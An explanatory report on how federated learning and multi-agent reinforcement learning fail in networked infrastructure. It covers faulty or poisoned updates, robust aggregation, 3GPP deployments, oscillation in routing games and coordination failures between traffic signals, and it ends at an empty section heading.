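# Safety and reliability risks of decentralised multi-agent and federated learning in networked infrastructure

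## How networks of learning nodes work and where they can fail

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the model's predictions fit a body of data. Usually the data are first gathered in one place, but the companies that run mobile networks, power lines, water mains and traffic signals often cannot do that, because some of the data are private, belong to another firm or are too bulky to move. A controller at the edge of a network may also have to act before a distant data centre could respond. The alternative is to put a learning program at each site and connect the programs. Each participant is called a node, and can be something such as a phone, a base station, a water utility or an inverter, the device that feeds a solar panel's output into the grid.

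In federated learning, nodes keep their own data but train one model together. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each node learns to control something, such as a traffic signal or a radio transmitter, in an environment that other nodes also control. In both cases, a problem at one node can spread to healthy nodes, and how it spreads depends on what the nodes share.

### One round of federated averaging

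Federated averaging, the basic method of federated learning, comes from a Google paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). It runs in rounds and was designed to train models on what people type and photograph without copying any of that data to a data centre.

A server holds the current model. At the start of a round it selects a random fraction of the nodes and sends them a copy. Each selected node trains the copy on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction each parameter would have to move to reduce the error on them, and moves it a little that way. The node then sends back its update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and the parameters it received. The server averages the updates, giving more weight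 to nodes with more data, and adds the result to the old model:

new model = old model + (n₁/n) × Δ₁ + (n₂/n) × Δ₂ + … 

Here Δ₁ is the update from node 1, n₁ is the number of training examples at node 1, and n is the total number of examples across all participating nodes. McMahan and colleagues write the formula with whole models in place of updates, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. Any formula that combines many updates into one is an aggregation rule.

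Suppose three base stations want to forecast their traffic an hour ahead, and the model is as small as a model can be: take the current traffic and multiply it by a single parameter w. At the start w is 1.00, so the forecast is that the next hour will look like this one. Station A has records of 100 hours, station B of 300 and station C of 600. Each trains on its own records. A's update comes out at +0.04, B's at +0.02 and C's at −0.01. The server computes

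0.1 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.6 × (−0.01) = 0.004

and the new w is 1.004. It goes out to the stations, and the next round begins. Real models differ mainly in size. One of the image networks in the Google experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, and the server does this sum for every one of them.

If a software error at station A shifts the decimal point by two places, A sends +4.00, the average update becomes 0.40 and the new w is 1.40. All three stations now forecast 40% more traffic for the next hour than they are carrying, although A held only a tenth of the data. B and C made no mistake, and their forecasts would have stayed fairly accurate if each had trained alone. The server could not have checked A's figure against A's records, because the design is meant to keep those records at A.

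Averaging models can produce a bad model even when every node is sound. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it fitted the full set of images clearly better than either network did. The server therefore begins every round by sending out a common model. The method also reduces communication, which was the scarce resource for phones that would join only while charging and on wi-fi. In controlled experiments, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the older practice of exchanging a gradient after every step.

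Those experiments assumed that nodes work correctly. The paper notes that any deployed system would also have to handle clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates, but leaves this problem out of scope. A large literature has since addressed it. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) reviews more than 200 papers on attacks and defences.

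### Learning without a server, and learning to act

A central server is a single point of failure, and somebody has to own it. Gossip learning needs no server. Each node trains for a while, averages its model with its neighbours' models, and repeats. If the three stations are in a line, so that A and C can each reach only B, one exchange changes models of 1.04, 1.02 and 0.99 to 1.03, about 1.017 and 1.005, halving the gap between the highest and the lowest. More exchanges bring the models closer together but use more of the links' capacity. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, worked out how to balance the number of exchanges against the number of local training steps, with tests on standard image collections. Swarm learning also has no server, but it adds a blockchain, a shared ledger that no participant can alter unnoticed, to decide who may join and to coordinate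 the merging of models.

A forecast does not choose an action, so a node that controls equipment also needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the node observes. In reinforcement learning, the controller learns its policy by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a score for the result (the reward), and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. For a traffic signal, the reward might be the negative of the number of cars waiting, so that fewer waiting cars give a higher reward.

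Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such controllers into one environment. For example, a growing number of radio networks follow the open radio access network design, in which standard interfaces let an operator run control programs from different suppliers on the same masts. Programs that act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second are called xApps, and slower ones are called rApps. An xApp can use reinforcement learning to adjust, for instance, the signal level at which a phone moves from one cell to the next. He, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI-RAN* that spreading control over many learning programs scales better than relying on one, but adds coordination overhead, conflicts between the programs, and non-stationarity.

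The last of these, non-stationarity, arises because while one controller is learning, the others are changing their behaviour too, so an action that worked last week may not work in the same situation today. He and colleagues have a reason to dwell on the drawbacks of existing designs, since they are promoting their own, which they tested in simulation. But this drawback is hardly a matter of opinion, because it follows from having more than one learner.

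In federated reinforcement learning, controllers learn by trial and reward, each in its own environment, and pool their policies by exchanging updates. Base stations in a hundred different towns could share their experience this way, even though no two serve the same user.

### A shared model, a shared environment, or both

Those hundred base stations affect one another only through the model they share. The same is true of phones that train a common keyboard model, since what one person types does not change what another person wants to type. In such a system, harm spreads only through updates. An update may be faulty, like station A's with its misplaced decimal point, or it may be poisoned, meaning that someone deliberately corrupted a node's data or its update to damage or steer the model. Steering is harder to notice than damage because an attacker can plant a backdoor, a flaw that appears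 only on inputs the attacker chooses, while the model continues to perform well for everyone else.

Neighbouring traffic signals, by contrast, may exchange no updates, yet each releases the cars that arrive at the next junction. Inverters on one power line affect one another through the line's voltage, and control programs in a radio network do so through the cells they both adjust. Here the shared environment couples the nodes, and the typical problems are non-stationarity and coordination failure, which are easily confused. Non-stationarity lasts only while some node is still learning, so an operator can end it by freezing every policy. Coordination failure is a bad joint outcome of controllers that each work as designed when alone. It can persist among frozen policies and can also occur among controllers that never learned.

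He and colleagues describe how this would look in a radio network. One function manages handovers, another balances load, and a third saves energy. Each adjusts thresholds or transmission power without regard to the others. Unresolved conflicts make the settings swing back and forth from one decision to the next, which increases signalling traffic and worsens service. Their account is an engineering argument, not a measurement on a live network, but it explains why testing the functions one at a time would miss the problem, since each would pass.

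A bad model that controls physical equipment also alters the system its next training data will come from, whereas a bad keyboard model makes bad suggestions until somebody replaces it. *Balancing the trilemma* (Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez, 2026), a survey of attack and anomaly detection for such equipment, describes a loop in which sensors measure, software decides, and pumps or switches act, which changes what the sensors measure next. Its example is an industrial controller that receives false sensor data and over-pressurises a pipe.

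When nodes share both a model and an environment, the two routes by which faults spread reinforce each other. If each of the three base stations hands some users over to its neighbours whenever it forecasts a rush, then with w at 1.40 all three forecast a rush at the same moment, and each tries to shed users while receiving those the others are shedding. The stations then train on this traffic to compute their next updates, so the disturbance may well outlast the software error that caused it, and an engineer who inspects station A a day later may find nothing wrong. A milder version can occur without any error, because nodes with identical policies respond to the same signal in the same way, and a response that is sensible for one station can be a poor one when fifty make it at once.

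The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of failure does not fix the other. Screening updates does not prevent conflicts between two xApps that never exchange updates, and arbitration between controllers does not repair a poisoned keyboard model.

### Why a bad update does not reveal its cause

A node can send a wrong update because of a fault or an attack, and operators need to know which because the two call for different responses. A fault is accidental, as when a water meter sticks or a new software release changes the units of a measurement. The faulty node will probably keep misbehaving in much the same way until someone repairs it. An attacker wants the model to fail, or to fail in a particular way, and may adapt by observing which updates the server rejects and sending subtler ones next time. An attacker may also control several nodes and have them back each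 other up. Pinto and colleagues cite a US intelligence report that foreign adversaries have manipulated water and energy systems, but do not tie those incidents to learned models.

An aggregation rule often cannot distinguish a fault from an attack, because it works only on numbers and both can produce the same ones. In the earlier round, station A might have sent +0.04 because a stadium had opened nearby and traffic really was climbing from hour to hour, because its counter was registering some connections twice, or because someone had altered its records to push up the forecast for the whole network. The update is the same in each case, so no formula applied to 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01 can identify the cause.

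Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether through fault or malice. Robust aggregation limits the influence of a minority of bad updates, whatever their cause, for example by taking the median instead of the average. It would have stopped the slipped decimal point, but it would also have discounted the update from the stadium.

That drawback is more serious in infrastructure, where honest nodes' data normally differ from one another (heterogeneity). A city-centre mast and a rural one, for example, have little in common. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity produces skewed updates that attackers can exploit, and that it also undermines robust aggregation itself. A node with strange updates may be broken or hostile, but it may also be the only one with data from the burst main or blackout that the operator most wants the model to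 recognise.

Evidence about the cause therefore has to come from outside the update, such as from device logs, maintenance records and timing. An anomaly that began on the day of a software release is probably a bug, whereas several unrelated nodes starting to push the model in the same direction is a reason to suspect deliberate manipulation. Using this evidence requires knowing which node sent each update. McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging does not need that information, so updates can be sent without identifying the sender. This helps protect phone users' privacy but makes diagnosis harder, because the server cannot look up the sender's history.

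A coordination failure involves no broken node and no attacker, so an investigation that looks for a single device at fault will not find one.

### What is in service in 2026

Telecoms have gone furthest, at least in their published standards. The international body 3GPP sets the standards for mobile networks and publishes them in numbered releases. Since Release 15 these have included a network data analytics function (NWDAF), a component in the core of a 5G network that collects data from other components and returns statistics and predictions. According to *Advanced Technologies for Network Automation and AI/ML in 3GPP Release 18*, a report from the Japanese operator DOCOMO by Bakhshi, Sama and colleagues, Release 17 allowed an operator to run several of these functions but gave them no means of interacting, so each had to train its models from scratch on whatever data it could reach.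 Release 18 introduced federated learning among them. Each function registers its abilities in a directory. One acts as server, finds suitable partners in the directory, sends them the model, then collects and combines their updates, much as described above. The partners report on their own condition during training, and the server can add or drop them.

In Release 18, all partners must hold the same kinds of data. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes how Release 19 lifts that restriction by adding vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different facts about the same subjects. For example, one might know where a phone is and another how much traffic it generates. Application providers outside the operator's own network can take part through a gateway. The security provisions the paper describes cover authorisation to act as the server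 and encryption of the exchange, and a draft 3GPP security study raises the question of how to authorise the other participants. These measures help against intruders, but they don't protect against an authorised participant that sends a wrong update because its counter is broken. Release 18's analytics function is more useful there, because it can compare its predictions with what then happened and, if accuracy has dropped, notify the components relying on them to stop using them. This works whatever the cause of the error, but only after the bad model has gone into use.

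The 3GPP architecture specification, *23.501v20.2.0*, lists federated learning among the tasks of the analytics function, but a given installation may support only some of these tasks, and operators decide which to switch on. A white paper on Huawei's core-network products, published by the operators' trade association GSMA (2026), claims that the function is in commercial use in multiple countries. This is a supplier's statement, and it does not show whether any of those operators train federated models. Public reports by operators of federated training in live service are hard to find. Research on the idea dates back to at least 2023, when *Federated learning for performance prediction in multi-operator environments* (Lan, Taghia and colleagues, 2023) outlined a scheme for several operators to train a shared predictor of service quality.

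Learned control of the radio network has got further than federated training, with results from live networks. Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*, a reprinted company release, reports rApps that adjust antennas around the clock without human intervention, with gains of up to 8.9% in downlink throughput, and announces a national rollout of the controller that hosts them. Converge Digest's *T-Mobile and Ericsson Trial AI-Native RAN Scheduler on Live 5G Advanced Network* (2026) reports that in May 2026 T-Mobile was running large-scale live-traffic trials of a neural network that predicts radio conditions. T-Mobile and Ericsson claimed up to 15% more downlink throughput than with rule-based methods. Deutsche Telekom (2026) is at an earlier stage with a model that estimates how buildings and vehicles distort a phone's signal. The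 model raised uplink throughput by 10–15% in two laboratories, and a field trial is still to come.

These are the companies' own figures, and "up to" marks them as upper limits. They also measure the benefit of a single program or feature, not how it behaves alongside others that adjust the same cells. For now, such overlap may be less common than the marketing suggests. An analyst quoted in TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* said that many firms claim to offer rApps but few have shown them working in production over the open interfaces. The networks that could host them are growing, though. Broadband Breakfast's *8 Years After Its Founding at Mobile World Congress* (2026) puts the open network of the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile at 350,000 cells and reports that AT&T is moving to full deployment across the United States.

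The public evidence for power, water and transport is thinner and comes mostly from universities. Published work on learning traffic signals and on inverters that learn to regulate voltage relies heavily on simulators. Federated detection of attacks and anomalies has its own sizeable literature. Pinto and colleagues searched five databases for journal articles from 2023 onwards, starting with 744 records, and list a scarcity of physical testbeds and limited resilience against advanced attacks among the main gaps. Utilities may be running such detectors without announcing it, but very few people have published results from using these systems with real pumps and feeders. A good score on recorded data should therefore be treated as a reason to build a pilot, but not yet as a reason to rely on the result.

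## Two routes and many learning users: how a network starts to oscillate

A learning program that works for a few users in a pilot may become unstable once everybody runs it. The simplest case has two routes between the same two points, such as two roads, two data links or two wireless networks within reach of the same phones. Each route gets slower as more users choose it, and each user runs a program that learns which route to prefer. None of the programs is faulty or hostile. They exchange no updates and affect each other only through the load they put on the routes.

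Game theorists call this a routing game. They have proved that many learning rules lead the users to an equilibrium, a split at which nobody gains by switching. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that one of the most widely used rules no longer settles at an equilibrium once demand passes a threshold. Its results are theorems about an idealised network, illustrated with numerical plots.

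### How the users learn

Let N be the total demand and x the share of users on route 1. Each user's delay is αNx on route 1 and βN(1−x) on route 2, where α and β measure how steeply delay rises as each route fills. The two delays are equal at the equilibrium share, b = β/(α+β). If the routes are identical, b is 0.5.

Each user picks a route at random, with a certain probability for each. After every round, the user's program looks at what both routes cost and multiplies the probability of each route by (1−ε) raised to the power of its cost. It then rescales the two numbers so that they add up to one. This rule is known as multiplicative weights. The learning rate ε lies between 0 and 1, and a higher rate means a stronger reaction to the last round. With a very large number of users who all start alike and learn alike, the share on route 1 equals each user's probability of choosing it, and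 the next share x′ follows from the present one:

x′ = x / (x + (1−x)·exp(a(x−b)))

Here a = (α+β)·N·ln(1/(1−ε)), where N is demand and ε is the learning rate. The quantity a measures how strongly the whole population reacts to an imbalance. When ε is small, the logarithm is nearly equal to ε, so doubling the number of users has about the same effect on a as doubling the learning rate.

The formula is easier to follow in terms of the odds, x/(1−x). Each round multiplies the odds by exp(−a(x−b)), which lowers their logarithm by a(x−b). The odds fall when route 1 is too full and rise when it is too empty.

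### The stability condition

Suppose the share is slightly off balance, at b + d. Near b, the logarithm of the odds changes 1/(b(1−b)) times as fast as the share itself, so it stands d/(b(1−b)) above its equilibrium value. The update subtracts a·d from it. Converting back to shares gives

new deviation = d × (1 − a·b(1−b))

The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier in brackets lies between −1 and 1. Since a and b(1−b) are both positive, a·b(1−b) must be less than 2. For two identical routes, b(1−b) is 0.25, so a must be less than 8.

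In this example, the two routes are identical and 60% of users start on route 1. At a = 4 the multiplier is zero, and the share on route 1 returns to about 0.50 in a single round. At a = 12 the multiplier is −2, so each correction overshoots to the other side and, at first, roughly doubles the imbalance. The share goes from 0.60 to 0.31, then 0.81, then 0.09. The swings stop growing because the share must stay between 0 and 1, and it settles near a permanent swing between 0.93 and 0.07. Chotibut and colleagues prove that with identical routes, every value of a above 8 leads to such a two-step swing from almost any starting point.

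Route 1 was crowded, so it made sense for each program in this example to shift towards route 2. But all the programs detected the same crowding and shifted at the same time.

The swing raises total cost because most users are on the crowded route at any moment. At a = 12, 93% of users are on one route and 7% on the other, so the average load a user meets is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87 of the total, compared with 0.50 in balance. Total cost is therefore about 1.74 times the optimum. As demand grows further, the ratio approaches 2, its maximum, where all users take the same route and switch together.

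The price of anarchy, the usual measure of inefficiency in such networks, would not have revealed the risk of oscillation. It is the ratio of total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest achievable total cost. In this game the ratio is exactly 1 at any level of demand, which suggests no loss, but it only matters if the users reach the equilibrium.

### Why averages look normal

At a = 12 the mean of 0.93 and 0.07 is 0.50, exactly the equilibrium share. Chotibut and colleagues show that the long-run average share equals the equilibrium share b however large the swings are. Over many rounds, the logarithm of the odds falls by a times the sum of the deviations x−b. It can't fall or rise without limit, because users return to a nearly empty route, which is less congested. The sum of the deviations therefore stays bounded, so their average goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

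An operator who watches hourly averages of a network that swings every minute would thus see two well-balanced links. The problem shows only in the spread of the readings or in the peaks, which here reach nearly twice the load each link should carry. The model's linear costs also set no limit on a link's capacity. A real link sized for 60% of the traffic would queue or drop data at 93%, so the damage could well exceed the factor of 1.74.

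A user who switched the program off and stayed on one route would incur that route's average cost, which equals the equilibrium cost. Everyone who kept learning would incur 1.74 times as much. The programs can't detect this difference by comparing the routes, since both have the same average cost.

Freezing every program would remove the non-stationarity and stop the swings, but it could leave the load split 93 to 7. Setting each program to the average of its past probabilities works better in this model because that average is the balanced split.

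When the routes are unequal, behaviour is harder to predict. At b = 0.7, the equilibrium loses its stability at a ≈ 9.5. As demand rises further, a two-step cycle becomes a four-step cycle, and the cycle length keeps doubling until the pattern becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every b other than 0.5, there is a level of demand above which cycles of every length exist. There is also an uncountable set of starting shares for which the paths from any two keep coming arbitrarily close and separating again forever.

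The theorem guarantees only that such starting points exist, and a typical one may not behave this way. In the paper's numerical plots, bands of chaos alternate with bands in which the load settles into a regular cycle. For some settings, such as b = 0.61 over part of the range of demand, two cycles coexist, and the starting load determines which one the network ends up in. The long-run cost then also depends on the starting load, so a test from one starting load is weak evidence about the others.

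### Why a small pilot can pass

For identical routes with α+β = 1, the condition a < 8 limits the learning rate to about 0.077 when demand is 100 units, 0.008 when it is 1,000, and 0.0008 when it is 10,000. A supplier cannot choose a safe rate without knowing how many users will run the program.

The same happens if demand stays constant but more users adopt the program. Suppose a fraction p of the users learn while the rest keep splitting in the proportion b. This case follows from Chotibut and colleagues' equations for two groups of users when one group's learning rate is zero, though they do not discuss it. A shift in the learners' split now causes only a fraction p of the imbalance it would cause if everyone learned, so the map for their share is the old one with p·a in place of a. The following results are for the network with a = 12 and identical routes.

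| Users who run the program | p·a | Multiplier per round | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 | returns gradually to balance |
| 33% | 4 | 0 | returns almost at once |
| 50% | 6 | −0.5 | overshoots, then settles |
| 80% | 9.6 | −1.4 | route 1 swings between 76% and 24% of all users |
| 100% | 12 | −2 | route 1 swings between 93% and 7% of all users |

A trial with a tenth of the users would pass, and one with a third would look even better, since the network would correct imbalances faster than before. At around half, the network overshoots before settling, which is the first warning. Past two thirds, the swings no longer stop. If the other users split in a proportion other than b, the exact limit changes, but the factor p remains. Besides average performance, a pilot therefore has to measure how quickly disturbances die out and whether the network overshoots,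 and the operator has to extrapolate from those measurements to full adoption.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model has identical users who all know both costs and all update at once. Real users differ, but differences alone do not remove the instability. Chotibut and colleagues extend the model to two groups that learn at different rates. They prove that the combined flow still averages out to the equilibrium, but their simulations show complicated patterns that do not settle. For small disturbances around a common split, the stability condition has the same limit but applies to the average of the users' values of a, so cautious users offset hasty ones.

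Other extensions in the paper suggest that the problem is more general. Chaos also arises at high demand with three or more routes, even identical ones. If cost grows with a power of the load, a grows with the same power of demand, so if cost grows with the square of the load, doubling the users quadruples a. The average flow may then no longer match the equilibrium, but the average costs of the two routes still do. The extension to a finite number of users is weaker because the proof assumes that they all start with the same probabilities, which the paper concedes is not typical.

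Later work varied the learning rule. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) studies a wider family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, and finds chaos in almost all two-route games that are not fully symmetric when demand is high enough. Programs that adjust their own learning rates stabilise games with two players and two choices each, but *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) finds that this does not extend to large populations.

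The exact form of the rule does matter, though. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) compared the exponential rule above with a linear variant that multiplies each probability by 1 − ε·cost. With two users, two identical routes and a very high learning rate, the exponential rule cycles while the linear one converges. They prove that the linear rule converges in every game of this type, provided that 1 − ε·cost stays positive for every possible cost. The highest possible cost rises with the number of users, so the learning rate that the proof permits still falls as the network grows.

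This assumes that users know how well both options perform, but a phone on one wireless network usually can't tell how fast the other would have been. Some learning rules don't need that information, and Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which mobile devices used one of them to choose among networks. With only 20 devices and three networks, neither that rule nor multiplicative weights settled, and both did worse than simple greedy choice. Appavoo and colleagues attribute this to slow convergence, so their result supports the general concern about these rules but not the prediction of growing swings.

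Oscillation depends most on whether users update simultaneously. If exactly one user at a time moves to a better route, convergence is certain, as Palaiopanos and colleagues note, but the network may not converge if two or more move together. For example, if two users start on the same route and both switch to the empty one, they end up sharing a route again and can keep switching together forever.

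### Evidence from traffic

Real drivers react to out-of-date information, though they do not move in rounds. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models two identical roads on which drivers favour whichever road an app reports as faster. The drivers follow a fixed formula and do not learn. When the information is current, a small imbalance between the roads dies away. When it is delayed, drivers keep choosing the road that was faster when traffic was measured, and they fill it up until the app reports the change and they all switch to the other road. Beyond a critical delay, the swings grow until one road holds so many cars that fewer leave than enter. Almost every new driver then takes the other road, and it jams too. The two roads could carry the same traffic without difficulty if the information were current.

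Krall and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated individual vehicles on a five-by-five grid of junctions, with 100 runs for each setting. The central streets, which were already busy, overloaded as the delay grew.

Even perfectly current information can cause oscillation if the roads respond slowly. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, analysed two parallel highways on which an app continuously shifts drivers towards the less crowded one, using the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights. The system settles in free-flowing traffic, but when both highways are congested, cars leave each at its maximum rate and the queues grow and shrink forever. The app keeps shifting drivers towards the shorter queue until the two queues are equal. At that moment the split of arriving cars is most uneven, so the queue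 that was shorter becomes the longer one.

Traffic planners had run into this in simulations. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* (1997) describes software that repeatedly simulated a set of trips and re-routed some of them according to the resulting travel times. Traffic jumped back and forth between alternative routes from one run to the next.

Field evidence is much harder to find. Bianchin and Pasqualetti use highway sensor data alongside their simulations, but only to illustrate the theory. Krall and colleagues leave the size of the effect in real street networks to future work. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), which examines how navigation apps could make a network less efficient, also uses a model. None of this work shows that a navigation app or a learned router has caused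 lasting oscillation in a live network. To show that, researchers would need detailed load measurements, a record of what the programs recommended, and ideally a period in which the operator varied how many users received the recommendations.

### Damping and taking turns

The obvious remedy is a lower learning rate, but this slows the response when a link fails or demand suddenly shifts. Theorists often let the rate shrink over time, for example in proportion to 1/√n after n rounds. But Chotibut and colleagues show that if the number of users grows in proportion to √n, the two effects cancel and the network stays chaotic. The mathematical guarantee for shrinking rates also takes longer to become useful in large networks. It limits how much worse a user does than with the best fixed route, and the limit is roughly proportional to the highest possible delay divided by the square root of the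 number of rounds. If ten times as many users raise the highest possible delay tenfold, the same limit takes a hundred times as many rounds to reach.

Programs can also discount old experience. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that such memory loss can prevent chaos, and *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) notes that this holds only under certain conditions. However, preventing chaos does not guarantee equilibrium. The swing between 0.93 and 0.07 is perfectly regular, but its cost is still 74% higher than it should be.

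Krall and colleagues tested averaging past travel times when information is delayed. Averaging softens the reaction to momentary peaks, and on the two roads it raised the traffic the network could carry when the delay was long. But when the delay was about equal to the time needed to drive an empty road, averaging always made things worse, because an average also relies on old information. An engineer who adds smoothing without knowing the delay may therefore cause the oscillation that the smoothing was meant to prevent.

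Limiting how many users react at once avoids that particular problem. In the simulated street grid, when information was long delayed, the network could carry more traffic if only some drivers received it and the rest chose at random. At the longest delay, the network could perform better with no drivers informed than with all of them informed. When information was nearly current, informing every driver was best. The Dallas planners likewise reduced the percentage of trips they re-routed whenever oscillations became visible. They also randomly altered the travel times used for each trip by up to 30%, so that trips would not all respond alike. Without this variation, the oscillations were much stronger.

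Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose regulating how fast travellers react by controlling how often apps update their suggestions. In the routing game, users can instead take turns. If they form k equal groups and one group updates per round, each round's correction is only 1/k as large, and small disturbances die out as long as a·b(1−b) is less than 2k. With a = 12 and two groups, the total share on route 1 goes from 0.60 to 0.46, 0.51 and then 0.50, whereas simultaneous updates led to permanent swings. This works only if each group sees the load after the previous group has moved. If the measurement arrives late, both groups react to the same old figure and the benefit disappears.

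Taking turns also requires somebody to assign them, which is awkward when the programs come from competing suppliers. Random timing needs no such coordination. If each program updates with probability q in each round, the condition for small disturbances becomes q·a·b(1−b) < 2. But the right value of q depends on a, so somebody still has to know how many users the network has and how strongly their programs react.

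## Traffic signals that learn beside one another

In the routing game, one user more or less on a route hardly mattered. A traffic signal, by contrast, strongly affects its few neighbours through the cars it releases. If two neighbouring signals are both learning, each learns from traffic that the other keeps changing. This is the non-stationarity described in the introduction, and two junctions are enough to show it.

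### What a junction learns from

The usual mathematical description of several controllers in one environment is a Markov game. It consists of

- controllers numbered 1 to N, here one per junction;
- a set of states s, each describing the queues on every approach and the present lights;
- a set of actions for each controller, here the phases, meaning the permitted combinations of red and green;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), which give the chance that state s′ follows state s when the controllers take actions a₁ to a_N;
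- a reward for each controller.

The function P describes the streets and the drivers, and it stays the same throughout training. A single program that chose every action would therefore have a stable problem to learn. But junction 1 chooses only a₁. Junction 2 chooses a₂ according to its own policy π₂, which gives the probability of each action in each state. With two junctions, the transition probabilities that junction 1 experiences are

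P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over all of junction 2's actions. P₁ is an average over what junction 2 might do, so it changes whenever π₂ changes, even though P does not. With more neighbours, the product of all their policies takes the place of π₂.

Suppose junction 1 gives its side road a green light. If junction 2 releases its cars towards junction 1 at that moment, a long queue forms on junction 1's main road 90% of the time. If junction 2 holds them back, that happens 20% of the time. Early in training, junction 2 releases its cars in 30% of such situations, so the probability of a long queue is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Later, junction 2 has learned to release them 80% of the time, and the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The same action by junction 1 in the same state now usually leads to a long queue, whereas earlier in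 training it usually did not.

### Lost guarantees and stale experience

In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods of reinforcement learning, a controller keeps an estimate of how good each action is and corrects it after every trial. When there is only one state, the correction is

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (reward − old estimate)

where λ is the learning rate. For a single learner, the estimates converge to the true values if λ shrinks slowly and the learner keeps trying every action. The guarantee assumes that true values exist and stay put. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, point out that this assumption fails when another learner is present. The shrinking rate can even do harm, because a junction that formed its estimates early, while its neighbour behaved differently, then needs more and more new evidence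 to correct them.

Some guarantees hold even when agents learn beside one another. Claus and Boutilier prove that learners who share one reward and repeatedly play the same one-state game will almost surely reach an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time. But they warn that this may take too long to be useful in complicated games, and the equilibrium need not be a good one. The theorem also does not cover problems with many states, such as traffic.

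Non-stationarity also makes stored data less reliable. Many learning programs save their past experience and train on random samples from it, so they can use each record more than once. In the example above, if half of junction 1's records date from before junction 2 changed its policy, the chance of a long queue estimated from those records is about 59%, which is wrong for both junction 2's old policy and its current one.

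Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each old record by the probability that the neighbour would take the same action now, divided by the probability that it would have taken it then. A record in which junction 2 released its cars gets a weight of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and one in which it held them back gets 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. With these weights, the old records give the correct 76%. However, junction 1 needs to know what its neighbour did and with what probability, and a junction learning on its own doesn't have that information. The correction also can't supply experience of actions the neighbour never used to take.

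A simpler solution is to discard old records quickly. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) limited the store of its Q-learning signals to 1,000 records, which covers about 83 minutes of simulated traffic at one decision every five seconds. The paper's main method discards its data after each update and trains only on the latest ten minutes. This removes stale records, but the neighbours' policies still change between updates. Smaller updates reduce that problem but slow learning.

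### Why learners settle for less

Even when every learner settles down, the result can be poor. Claus and Boutilier show this with the climbing game, in which two learners receive the same reward. They can stand for two neighbouring signals, North and South, that each choose one of three timing plans:

| | South: plan 1 | South: plan 2 | South: plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North: plan 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
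| North: plan 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| North: plan 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both signals use plan 1. But at the start each signal tries plans more or less at random. Against a random partner, North's three plans average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and South's average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Plan 1 has a low average for both because the partner rarely matches it, so both shift towards plan 3 and earn 5.

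While South keeps to plan 3, North can raise the result from 5 to 6 by switching to plan 2. South can then raise it to 7 by switching to plan 2 as well. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the learners made both moves and then stopped. At 7, if either signal tries plan 1 alone, the result is −30. If South divides its choices between plans 1 and 2, plan 1 becomes North's best choice only when South already uses it more than about 73% of the time, which occasional exploration will not produce.

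The game also shows non-stationarity. The value of North's plan 2 rises from −5.7 to 6 and then to 7 only because South's behaviour changes. But the final failure has a different cause, since both learners have settled by then and freezing their policies would only preserve the value of 7.

Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observe their partner's actions and estimate a value for every combination of actions. These did little better than independent learners, because they still judged each action by its average result against the partner's past behaviour. More optimistic exploration can help. In a related game with two equally good outcomes and a penalty for mismatches, learners that favoured actions with high potential, weighted by how likely the partner was to match them, reached one of the best outcomes every time. Claus and Boutilier call these experiments preliminary, and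 the method requires learners to accept some penalties on the way, which on a road would be traffic jams.

The problem persists in algorithms developed since 1998. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test because many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes, and *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a method for reaching the better equilibrium.

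### Three remedies and their costs

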